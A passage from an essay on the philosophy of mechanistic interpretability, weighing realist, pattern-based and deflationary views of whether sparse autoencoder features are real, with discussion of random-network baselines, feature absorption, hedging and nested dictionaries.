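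There is some reason to expect the two kinds of pattern to overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the network's layer as a compressor too, since the layer has limited room and must keep what the task requires. But an SAE's training objective doesn't include the task, so the SAE may keep different information.

The pattern theorist's main reply is that we should describe not only the activations but also what the network does when an experimenter changes them. If later layers process colour separately from shape, then changing blue to red has the same effect on the output for circles, squares and triangles. With six latents we can state that effect once, whereas with nine we have to state it once for each shape. So the nine latents may give the shorter description of the activations while the six give the shorter description of how the network responds to changes.

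The dictionaries can also differ in how they handle new cases. If red triangles never appeared in the training data, a dictionary of combinations would have no latent for them, but one with separate latents for colours and shapes could still describe them.

This reply doesn't require every real pattern to correspond to one component of the network. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a response to critics of the use of language models in linguistics, applies Dennett's idea to grammatical structure in these models. It compares this structure to beliefs that people hold without having thought about them, such as the belief that the moon isn't made of cheese. It also warns that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't there, so claims about grammatical structure still need careful tests.

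A realist may answer that the pattern theorist has conceded the main point, because experiments show which variables the network uses and the rest only concerns how we describe them. The two views may agree about some networks. For the network that learned modular addition, an account in terms of five frequencies is short and predicts which deletions will harm its performance. If one dictionary gave the shortest account of a network's activations, outputs and responses to intervention, whatever the data and tolerance, a pattern theorist would have no reason to recommend another.

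Realists and pattern theorists disagree when different dictionaries best describe different data. If nine latents best describe the activations and six best describe the effects of changing them, a realist says that only the six are features of the network. A pattern theorist says that both sets are real, and recommends the six to anyone who wants to change what the network does. They disagree partly about the word "feature", but also about what further experiments will show. The realist expects a single set of variables to describe the data best as the experiments become more varied, whereas the pattern theorist thinks that several sets may continue to do equally well.

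## The view that features belong to the description and not to the network

Realists and pattern theorists agree that a good dictionary picks out something in the network, but strong deflationists deny this. On their view, a researcher who says that a model has a consent feature is conveniently summarising a very complicated object, and the word "feature" names no part of the model. We talk the same way about the average family with 1.7 children. Facts about families make the figure right or wrong, even though no actual family has 1.7 children.

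Philosophers have reached similar positions by different routes, and some of them stop well short of strong deflationism.

### Egan on vehicles and content

The philosopher Frances Egan writes about brains in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, but her account carries over easily to neural networks. She is a realist about the vehicles of representation, which in a network might be directions, and a deflationist about their content.

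Her simplest example is a device that adds. We need two mappings to describe it as an adder. One groups its physical states into types, so that any voltage close to 3 volts, for example, counts as the same state. The other assigns numbers to the types, such as 2 and 3 to a pair of inputs and 5 to the output they cause. The grouping captures how the device works, while the numbers are our interpretation. The device would go through the same states if nobody had ever thought of them as numbers.

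She treats content about the outside world in a similar way. One state in a frog's visual system makes the frog flick out its tongue. Flies, frog food and small dark moving things all tend to produce that state, so it is unclear which of them the state represents. Egan thinks it depends on what we want to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" an account of how its visual mechanism works. We can explain how the frog catches its food without choosing between them, by describing the internal process and what usually sets it off. The content is a "gloss" that connects this explanation to the ability we wanted to understand. It also lets us say when the frog has made a mistake. A frog that strikes at a drifting seed is wrong if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

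Suppose a latent is active when a patient agrees to surgery, when a website visitor accepts tracking, and when a landlord lets a tenant keep a dog. "Consent", "permission" and "saying yes to a request" all fit. On Egan's account, we choose among these labels by what we want to explain, and no further fact about the network makes one of them correct. The direction can still be real. Egan explicitly allows patterns of activation in a network's hidden units to be vehicles, provided they help to cause what the network does.

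This makes her account compatible with realism about features. A realist claims that a network has one privileged set of variables, which is a claim about vehicles. A realist could also believe that the English names we give those variables are only glosses. Strong deflationism requires a further argument that the vehicles depend on us too.

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's combination of realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content will collapse into pragmatism about both or realism about both. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something they already care about, such as the appearance of a cue, and then adjust the vehicle and its supposed content together. They may start with the firing rates of single cells and end up with the timing of activity across a whole population. If our purposes determine the content, and we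 use the content to find the vehicle, then our purposes seem to affect what counts as a vehicle.

The objection applies well to probes, since a researcher who trains one to detect consent must first decide which texts count as examples. It applies less well to SAEs, which produce their directions before anyone labels them. In any case, the way we find something doesn't settle whether it depends on us. Geologists look for oil because people want it, but the oil was there already. Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, gives a similar answer to a commenter. She says that researchers begin by describing an ability in terms of content, but it doesn't follow that their eventual explanation must use content too.

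Realists about content also object. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) points out that the frog's state may represent something even if we can't say exactly what. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses how a network's states might get content. Training selects internal states for their effects, so a state could acquire the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and would then be in error if it became active for something else. But the frog's visual state also has a history of selection, and philosophers who rely on that history still disagree about which of the three contents it has. Training may likewise leave it uncertain whether a state represents "consent" or "permission" if the two nearly always went together in the training text.

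### Holism and the strips of paper

Holists about meaning think that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this idea, since they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. The features that SAEs find suggest a rival picture, in which the position of "king" may depend on the features it combines, such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and not on its neighbours. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the network might remove *ferocious* from "lion" and add *cuddly*.

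In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that although an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up latents, this doesn't show that those latents are the parts that make up its meaning. He compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be duplicates, and we could use the same strip to rebuild different words. But this overlap would come from the font and layout, and we would learn nothing from it about what the words mean.

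Grindrod is right that rebuilding an activation from parts proves very little, since any activation is the sum of endlessly many different sets of parts. His analogy also suggests that better evidence would be parts with regular effects. If a strip contained exactly the letters "un", adding it to "happy", "kind" or "fair" would reverse the meaning each time. If most strips had regular effects like this, we would have good reason to treat them as meaningful parts. Researchers look for such effects when they strengthen a feature and watch how the model's output changes, and Grindrod accepts that successful experiments suggest that features play a causal role.

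He also has arguments that don't depend on the analogy, including one from Fodor. If "red" means *coloured* plus something else, we should be able to take away *coloured* and have a meaning left over. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours already applies only to coloured things, so the *coloured* part is redundant. Features make this problem worse because they come in degrees, and it is hard to say what half the usual amount of *royal* would mean.

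Grindrod then looks at the four latents that are noticeably active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. One responds to forms of "grow" and is at 45% of its maximum activation. The others, at 8% to 15%, respond roughly to "-ing" endings, first-person contexts and verbs about the body. Most of the word's meaning seems to be in the first latent, so that meaning has hardly been divided. In a random sample from Gemma-2-2B, he found latents for salt, air conditioning systems and sports injuries, which are unlikely building blocks for other meanings. Larger dictionaries give even less reason to expect building blocks, since one with 34 million latents has far more entries than the language has words.

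Grindrod thinks we should treat features as meaningful units on a par with words and add them to the same network of similarities, rather than conclude that they are unreal. This works only if we can count the features, which is a problem because there is always another direction between any two. He appeals to the intuition that we don't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

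This kind of holism leads to strong deflationism only if nothing about a network matters except the distances between its activations. As the network with colours and shapes showed, distances alone give no reason to prefer one dictionary over another. But a network's later layers take dot products of activations with particular directions, so their output depends on more than distances. A layer that reads only colour, for example, will respond in the same way to a blue square and a blue circle, however far apart their activations are.

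### Whether better units will replace features

Churchland expects neuroscientists to stop talking about beliefs once they have a better theory. An eliminativist about features likewise thinks that "feature" belongs to an early theory of neural networks, and expects interpretability researchers to drop the term when they find units that work better.

The field's short history gives this view some support. Williams and colleagues note that researchers found that neurons, individual parameters and attention heads often didn't match functional roles, and turned to more abstract units. Some have since moved from directions in activation space to pieces of the weights. The view also has a precedent in the philosophy of older neural networks. Egan reports that the philosopher William Ramsey regards the units in these models as "mere causal relays", which pass effects along without representing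 anything.

An eliminativist, though, has to show that researchers will abandon the notion of features, not just revise it. Egan compares vehicles to genes, which biologists identify by grouping chemical structures according to their effects. Biologists have learned a great deal about those structures without concluding that genes don't exist. Researchers replaced their explanation of the middle layer in the network that learned modular addition, but kept the five frequencies.

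Many people who expect better units are realists about those units. Someone who rejects SAE latents because they think the network's true mechanisms are pieces of its weights still believes that the network has true mechanisms. Eliminativism supports strong deflationism only if no later set of units will correspond to the network's parts either, and a few failed candidates are weak evidence for that.

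### Plausible features in untrained networks

Deflationists can also point to experiments in which the usual methods found plausible features in networks that had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia, a public family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scrambled each model by replacing its weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. One scrambled version kept the trained token embeddings. They also used copies saved before training began. As a control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random embedding every time it occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

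They trained SAEs on all of these and tested 100 latents from each. A language model read passages that activated a latent and described what they had in common. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the chance that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

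In many settings, the scores for the scrambled models were close to those for the trained models, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap between trained and scrambled models was wider for the smallest model, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores differed between trained and random one-layer models.

Some of this is less surprising because text already has structure before a network processes it. If a token's embedding is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix changes the directions but keeps their coefficients, much as a rotation does. A ReLU complicates this, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure and may even increase it. They leave open which of these effects explains their results.

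The latents were often very simple. In one scrambled model, a latent was most active on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic description was of nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something", but the label "the token *Stark*" fits the examples better.

Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is divided equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the scrambled models it tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex from layer to layer. When they compared individual latents in the largest model, they found that only the trained version had latents that were active on many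 different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, a difference that wasn't visible in the average score.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted the SAE rather than altering the network. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the other three only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, so an analyst who looked only at reconstruction would not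 have noticed the failure.

They then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In the soft-frozen version, each direction could change as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction). In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stayed random, apart from its threshold. The table shows average results over three runs for one type of SAE, with 160 latents active at a time.

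| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept from five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They also tested automatic descriptions by having a language model use each one to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

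Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. They use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does as well on all of them. Across two models and several layers and types of SAE, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent detection in 21, and better editing in 20.

The editing test might require changing a model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At a later layer of the same model, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so we can learn little from its failure to beat the baselines there.

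The soft-frozen SAE, which did best at editing, is also much less random than it sounds. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $t$ is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

which has length one and a similarity of exactly 0.8 with $r$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature under this restriction. But it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. There is plenty of room for learning.

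### Replies from the pattern theorist and the realist

These experiments count against treating a high average score for automatic labels as proof that an SAE has found what a network learned. They don't show that the latents of trained networks correspond to nothing. Heap and colleagues explicitly deny that conclusion, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

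A pattern theorist can accept that the untrained networks contain real patterns. The token "Stark" recurs in text, a random network preserves that regularity, and a latent that tracks it can help shorten a description of the activations. The control by Heap and colleagues supports this reply. When they removed the consistent relation between words and activations, the labels stopped working, which would be surprising if a language model could invent a successful label for anything. The drawback of the reply is that it makes real patterns easy to find. A pattern theorist who wants to say what a network has *learned* must therefore look for patterns that an untrained copy lacks, such as the latents that respond to many different words with a common theme.

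A realist can say that an untrained network performs no successful computation for the SAE's latents to explain, because it predicts text very badly with or without the SAE's reconstructions. The artificial data also illustrate how a correct dictionary can exist while most tools miss it. But Korznikov and colleagues built that dictionary into the data, so the example can't show that language models have one. The top-k SAE's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

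The deflationist is still right that when an SAE's latents look meaningful, inspecting them doesn't tell us why. The explanation could be the network's own variables, regularities in the text, or a language model's ability to write plausible descriptions.

### What divides the three views

All three views are consistent with SAEs being useful, with some latents having misleading labels, and with our interests affecting the words we choose. They lead to different expectations about what happens when someone changes an SAE's settings, retrains it, or uses its output to change the network's behavior.

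| Question | Realism | Pattern view | Strong deflationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one setting of the tools right? | Yes, though we may not know which, and the right tool may not exist yet | Several can be, for different data and purposes | No, because the settings help to create the features |
| Should repeated training agree? | Yes, if the method works, apart from trivial differences | Partly, since different runs may find different real patterns | Only as far as the data and the tool force it to |
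| Do interventions pick out one set? | Yes, once they are varied enough | They rule out many sets but may leave several | No, because success doesn't show that a set names the network's parts |

Neither of the first two questions can settle the matter alone. Two runs might agree because the tool has the same bias each time, or disagree because training often gets stuck in a poor solution. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports an experiment in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting values shared just 30% of their features. A realist can attribute this to flaws in the SAEs, while a deflationist can take it as evidence that the network has no single set of features to find. Interventions are a more direct test because they involve the network's own behaviour. Strong deflationism would be very hard to defend if many varied interventions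 kept favouring the same set of variables over every serious rival, and realism would be very hard to defend if several quite different sets kept doing equally well.

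## How dictionary size and sparsity change the features found

Realists, pattern theorists and strong deflationists all accept that an SAE's latents depend on its width and sparsity level. They disagree about whether the differences come from faults that a better tool would remove.

### What a wider dictionary adds

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training SAEs of several widths on a small language model. One dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A wider dictionary had three latents for the same text, one active on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. Few people could pick out this third kind by eye, and the researchers learned of it from the split.

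Splitting isn't always so informative. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on both senses of "bank". In a wider dictionary, it might split into latents for "investment bank" and "river bank", which would be an improvement, or into latents that only detect the word.

Wider dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that narrower ones miss. Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual chemical elements in a larger dictionary but not in a smaller one. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the wider the dictionary had to be to contain a latent for it. So a missing latent may only mean that the concept is rare.

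In the same work, the number of latents in use showed no sign of levelling off as the dictionary grew. About 2% of the latents were never active in the dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million in use. By contrast, the number of weight components that Bushnaq and colleagues found in use hardly changed when they allowed for more. Either Claude 3 Sonnet has a very large number of features, or many of the extra latents in the larger dictionaries aren't features of the model.

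### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues wanted to distinguish new information in larger SAEs from finer divisions of information that smaller SAEs had already captured. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Their method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the narrower dictionary lacked the information it carries, and they call the latent novel. If adding it raises the error, the combined dictionary contains the same information twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent and use it to replace the similar latents already in the narrower dictionary.

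Testing every combination would take far too long, so they sorted latents by direction. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower dictionary is below 0.7 for GPT-2, or below 0.4 for Gemma. They chose these thresholds after checking which latents lowered the error when added alone.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the narrowest, and adding them all to the narrowest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart, so in this case the extra width produced many more novel latents than retraining did.

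Adding the novel latents and then swapping the others made it possible to move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. The swaps usually lowered L0, because the wider dictionaries represent the same information with fewer active latents. Some latents in the wider dictionaries also resembled several latents in the narrower one. We would expect this if the wider dictionaries had combined latents such as "blue" and "square" into "blue square", but splitting can't explain it.

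The division into novel and reconstruction latents is only approximate. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, an equal mixture of them has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, with each, which is just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of about 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even though it adds no information. At the threshold for Gemma, an equal mixture of six would still count as a reconstruction latent.

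### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues then tested whether the latents in a wide dictionary are atomic. They trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

The results were often easy to interpret. The direction for "Einstein" split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The direction for "rugby" split into sport, Ireland and words that start with R, and the one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, more surprisingly, Californian cities. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also closely resembled latents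 from an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar width.

So the narrower dictionaries are incomplete, and many latents in the wide one aren't atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives an SAE a canonical set, but they say they are uncertain whether such a set exists. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

A realist can also question the atomicity test. A meta-SAE is itself an SAE with a width and sparsity level that someone chose, so it might well have divided "Einstein" differently at other settings. The meta-SAE also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The missing 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists, such as Max Planck. If so, a complete list of units would still need an entry for Einstein, alongside entries for science and Germany.

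A pattern theorist can also point to their attempt to detect known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single latent in each GPT-2 dictionary. No width was best for every property. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, wider dictionaries tended to do worse, though not with every increase in width. The researchers therefore advise analysts to choose a width for the task.

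### General latents with holes in them

Some feature splitting is harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with an uppercase L. The two latents can be used together as a "starts with L" feature.

They also found a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they named feature absorption. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction was tilted slightly towards "starts with S". Its similarity with that direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the usual amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

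To check that this component mattered, the researchers had the model name the first letter of "short" and removed the contribution of one latent at a time. Removing the "short" latent did by far the most damage. They then took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's direction and repeated the test. This time, removing the latent had no significant effect. The model still treats "short" as a word that starts with S, but we can't see this from the latent that seems to stand for starting with S.

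The sparsity penalty causes this. Just as it favours one latent for blue squares over separate latents for "blue" and "square", it favours a single latent for "short" that includes the "starts with S" direction. The main "starts with S" latent then has to be inactive on "short", or the SAE would add that direction twice in its reconstruction.

The researchers confirmed this with artificial data made from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

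"A is for Absorption: Studying Feature Splitting and Absorption in Sparse Autoencoders" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Absorption would matter to anyone who uses a latent for consent to monitor a model. If consent to surgery is common enough in the training text to have its own latent, the general consent latent might be inactive in those cases.

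A pattern theorist has no reason to defend a dictionary like this. A general latent that stays active alongside a specific one can shorten the description, as the example of animals and birds showed. Absorption can lengthen the description even though it reduces the sparsity penalty.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow or too sparse

An analyst can reduce absorption by training a narrower SAE, but then a single latent can mix features that occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with one latent on data with two features. Feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 on 5%, always together with feature 1. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, although ideally it would have contained only feature 1.

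A short calculation shows why, leaving out the offsets and the sparsity penalty. If the latent points exactly along feature 1, the copy is perfect except when both features are present. The squared error is then 1, so the average is 0.050. If we mix in 0.24 as much of feature 2, the error rises from 0 to 0.053 when feature 1 is alone, but falls from 1 to 0.553 when both are present. The new average is

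$$0.20 \times 0.053 + 0.05 \times 0.553 \approx 0.038$$

which is lower, so training favours the mixture. The researchers call this feature hedging. It doesn't require one feature to depend on the other, since a correlation between them can be enough.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones. The movement shrank as the SAE's width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it always stayed above the level expected by chance. Widening an ordinary SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption.

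Setting L0 too low has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial data from 50 features, with an average of 11 present in each input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent.

Better training wouldn't have led the last of these SAEs to the correct dictionary, because its mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. The researchers proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it will always reduce the error. In a smaller example, where two features were present on average, they started an SAE at the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8, and training moved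 it away from that dictionary.

When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. In a language model, for example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of the feature for Harry Potter.

These results are awkward for the pattern view. If each strength takes 7 bits, the formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues gives about 63 bits for describing an input with five latents out of 50, and about 139 bits with eleven. For someone who can tolerate an error of 2.73, the mixtures give a short description, and the correct dictionary can't match that error with only five latents. The pattern view favors the correct dictionary only when the tolerance is strict, so at 2.73 the pattern theorist has to accept the mixtures as real patterns, although they correspond to nothing in the process that produced the data.

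Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, if it has one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average similarity between pairs of latents, because latents that contain pieces of the same features overlap more. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true value of 11. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In both, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 tests of detecting concepts from a few latents. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this standard.

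The researchers say their measure is better at ruling out bad values than at picking the best one, since the average is nearly flat over a wide range in some layers. *A is for Absorption* reports a different result for first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B, which were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. This suggests that the best sparsity level depends partly on what one wants to detect, though the results don't directly contradict each other, because the two groups used different types of SAE and the best value varied from letter to letter.

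There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. Some Gemma-2-2B latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. A realist could reply that each feature has its own correct threshold, and that L0 is only an average over them.

### Atomic interpretable units

All these tests measure how good a dictionary is, but not by the same standard. Zhang and Wang (2026) try to supply a common standard in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They argue that latents should be "atomic interpretable units" that match one to one with the concepts we want to explain, so that every concept has a latent, no two latents share a concept, no latent covers several concepts, and no latent goes unused. They also require that only a few latents are active at a time, because people can't follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

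If a layer has $n$ concepts, a dictionary with fewer than $n$ latents must leave out or combine some of them, and a dictionary with more than $n$ must contain unused or duplicate latents.

But $n$ depends on how finely we divide the concepts. Zhang and Wang say that the set of concepts must be fixed "at a stated explanatory granularity", and they call a unit "atomic" if an explanation of the chosen kind doesn't divide it further. An analyst interested in consent in general would therefore have a different value of $n$ for the same layer than one interested in its legal varieties. The framework lets us say that a dictionary is bad for a given purpose, which is what a pattern theorist wants, but it doesn't give a realist a single correct value of $n$.

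The study applied the framework to more than 600 SAEs. Most tests give every latent equal weight, but the study paid special attention to dominant latents, which account for the largest share of the total activity. A language model used a description of each latent to rank three passages by how active the latent was on each. Its rankings were exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The difference between the two groups is small and was absent in two of the seven types of SAE.

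Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In a typical SAE, a latent in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many close neighbours in direction as the average active latent. Some of these neighbours are active in different places, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active 316 times in a sample, on "the", and another 57 times, on possessives such as "whose", but they were active together only seven times. Yet pushing the model's activations along either direction had very similar effects on its output.

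This pair counts as two features if we go by when the latents are active, but may count as one if we go by their effect on the output. A realist can't settle the number by choosing a better dictionary width, because it depends on whether a feature's identity lies in its causes, its effects or both.

### Whether nested dictionaries recover a hierarchy

The best realist reply to feature splitting is that general and specific features can both belong to the network. A model might represent a comma both as punctuation and as a comma. In that case, the correct dictionary contains both the general and the specific latents, and a dictionary with only one kind is incomplete.

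Standard SAEs are badly suited to finding such a hierarchy, as Dorrell's proof showed. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to address this. Their SAE contains several dictionaries, each inside the next like Russian dolls, and training adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{h}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

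Here $\hat{h}_m$ is the copy made with only the first $m$ latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the values of $m$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Training kept only the strongest latents active, so the objective needed no separate sparsity penalty.

An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows how nesting dictionaries helps. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, active on "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one was no longer active on it. In a nested SAE, the smallest dictionary has to rebuild the activation for "Lily" without help from later latents, so the general latent must stay active. The nested SAE had latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general one that was still active on both names.

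On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nesting. It needed an average of one latent for each first letter, while the other needed three. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the nested SAE's latent directions and 55% in the other's, so the nested SAE's latents had fewer parts in common. The nested SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70%, compared with 72%). Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of wide SAEs are "artifacts of myopic training objectives".

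They are right about much of the absorption, which nested SAEs reduce, but these SAEs haven't yet found a canonical set of features. *Feature Hedging* shows that they hedge more because their inner dictionaries are narrow. Weighting the levels differently in training improves the balance between absorption and hedging but doesn't eliminate either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across sparsity levels or training runs.

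The analyst also has to choose the levels. Using three levels instead of five produced reconstructions that preserved the model's predictions better, but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly, but preserved the predictions less well and made the latents harder to describe. Bussmann and colleagues also tested nested SAEs on a model trained to play chess, where the position on the board supplies a list of features to look for. The nested SAEs did no better than other types on this model, and somewhat worse when many latents were active.

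The latents also don't form a simple tree. When the same researchers traced latents through ordinary SAEs of increasing width, some specific latents matched several general ones, and the researchers drew only the closest link to keep the diagrams readable. Similarly, consent to surgery belongs under both consent and medicine. There may therefore be no single ordering from general to specific, but this is no objection to realism, since a network's features could form a web.

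A deeper problem is that the activations may not determine where the general feature ends and the specific ones begin. Suppose a model represents each punctuation mark as a shared direction $p$ plus a direction $c_i$ for that mark. For any vector $v$,

$$p + c_i = (p + v) + (c_i - v)$$

so we can move $v$ from the specific features into the general one without changing any activation. If $p$ sometimes occurred alone, those cases would reveal its direction. Punctuation never does, because every punctuation mark is some particular mark. Consent may be an easier case, as people do write about consent in general.

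The direction of a nested SAE's general latent depends on the text used to train the SAE. In the simplest case, one latent without an offset must reconstruct the activations for commas and full stops, and all the directions are perpendicular and of length one. If the two marks are equally common, the best latent contains half as much of each mark's own direction as of the shared direction $p$. If 80% of the marks are commas, it contains 0.87 times as much of the comma's direction as of $p$, and 0.13 times as much of the full stop's. A different collection of text would therefore give a different "punctuation" latent for the same model.

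### Telling bad settings from rival descriptions

The evidence on settings is of two kinds, which people often conflate when they argue that features are subjective. One kind, which includes absorption, hedging and the mixtures that come from a low L0, mostly reflects faults in the tools. In artificial data, where the true features are known, we can check that the resulting latents are wrong. In language models, these faults produce latents that miss obvious cases or do worse at detecting concepts. Differences between faulty dictionaries are weak evidence about whether a correct one exists.

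Strong deflationists can't easily say that the settings simply create the features, because some settings fail by standards that the analyst doesn't control. They can still say that a good setting is only useful, since artificial data with built-in features can't show that language models have such features.

The pattern view is best supported by differences that remain when nothing has obviously gone wrong. Both descriptions are usable after the split between small and capital L, the best width depends on the property an analyst wants to detect, and a rare concept may get its own latent in one collection of text but not in another. A realist can explain the split with a hierarchy and the other two differences as limits on what a tool can find with a given dictionary size and amount of data. The punctuation example is harder to explain in this way, because the analyst could have every activation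 and a dictionary of unlimited size and still not know which direction is the general one. To identify it, a realist would have to look at what the later layers do with the activations.

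## Whether retraining and identifiability theorems single out one dictionary

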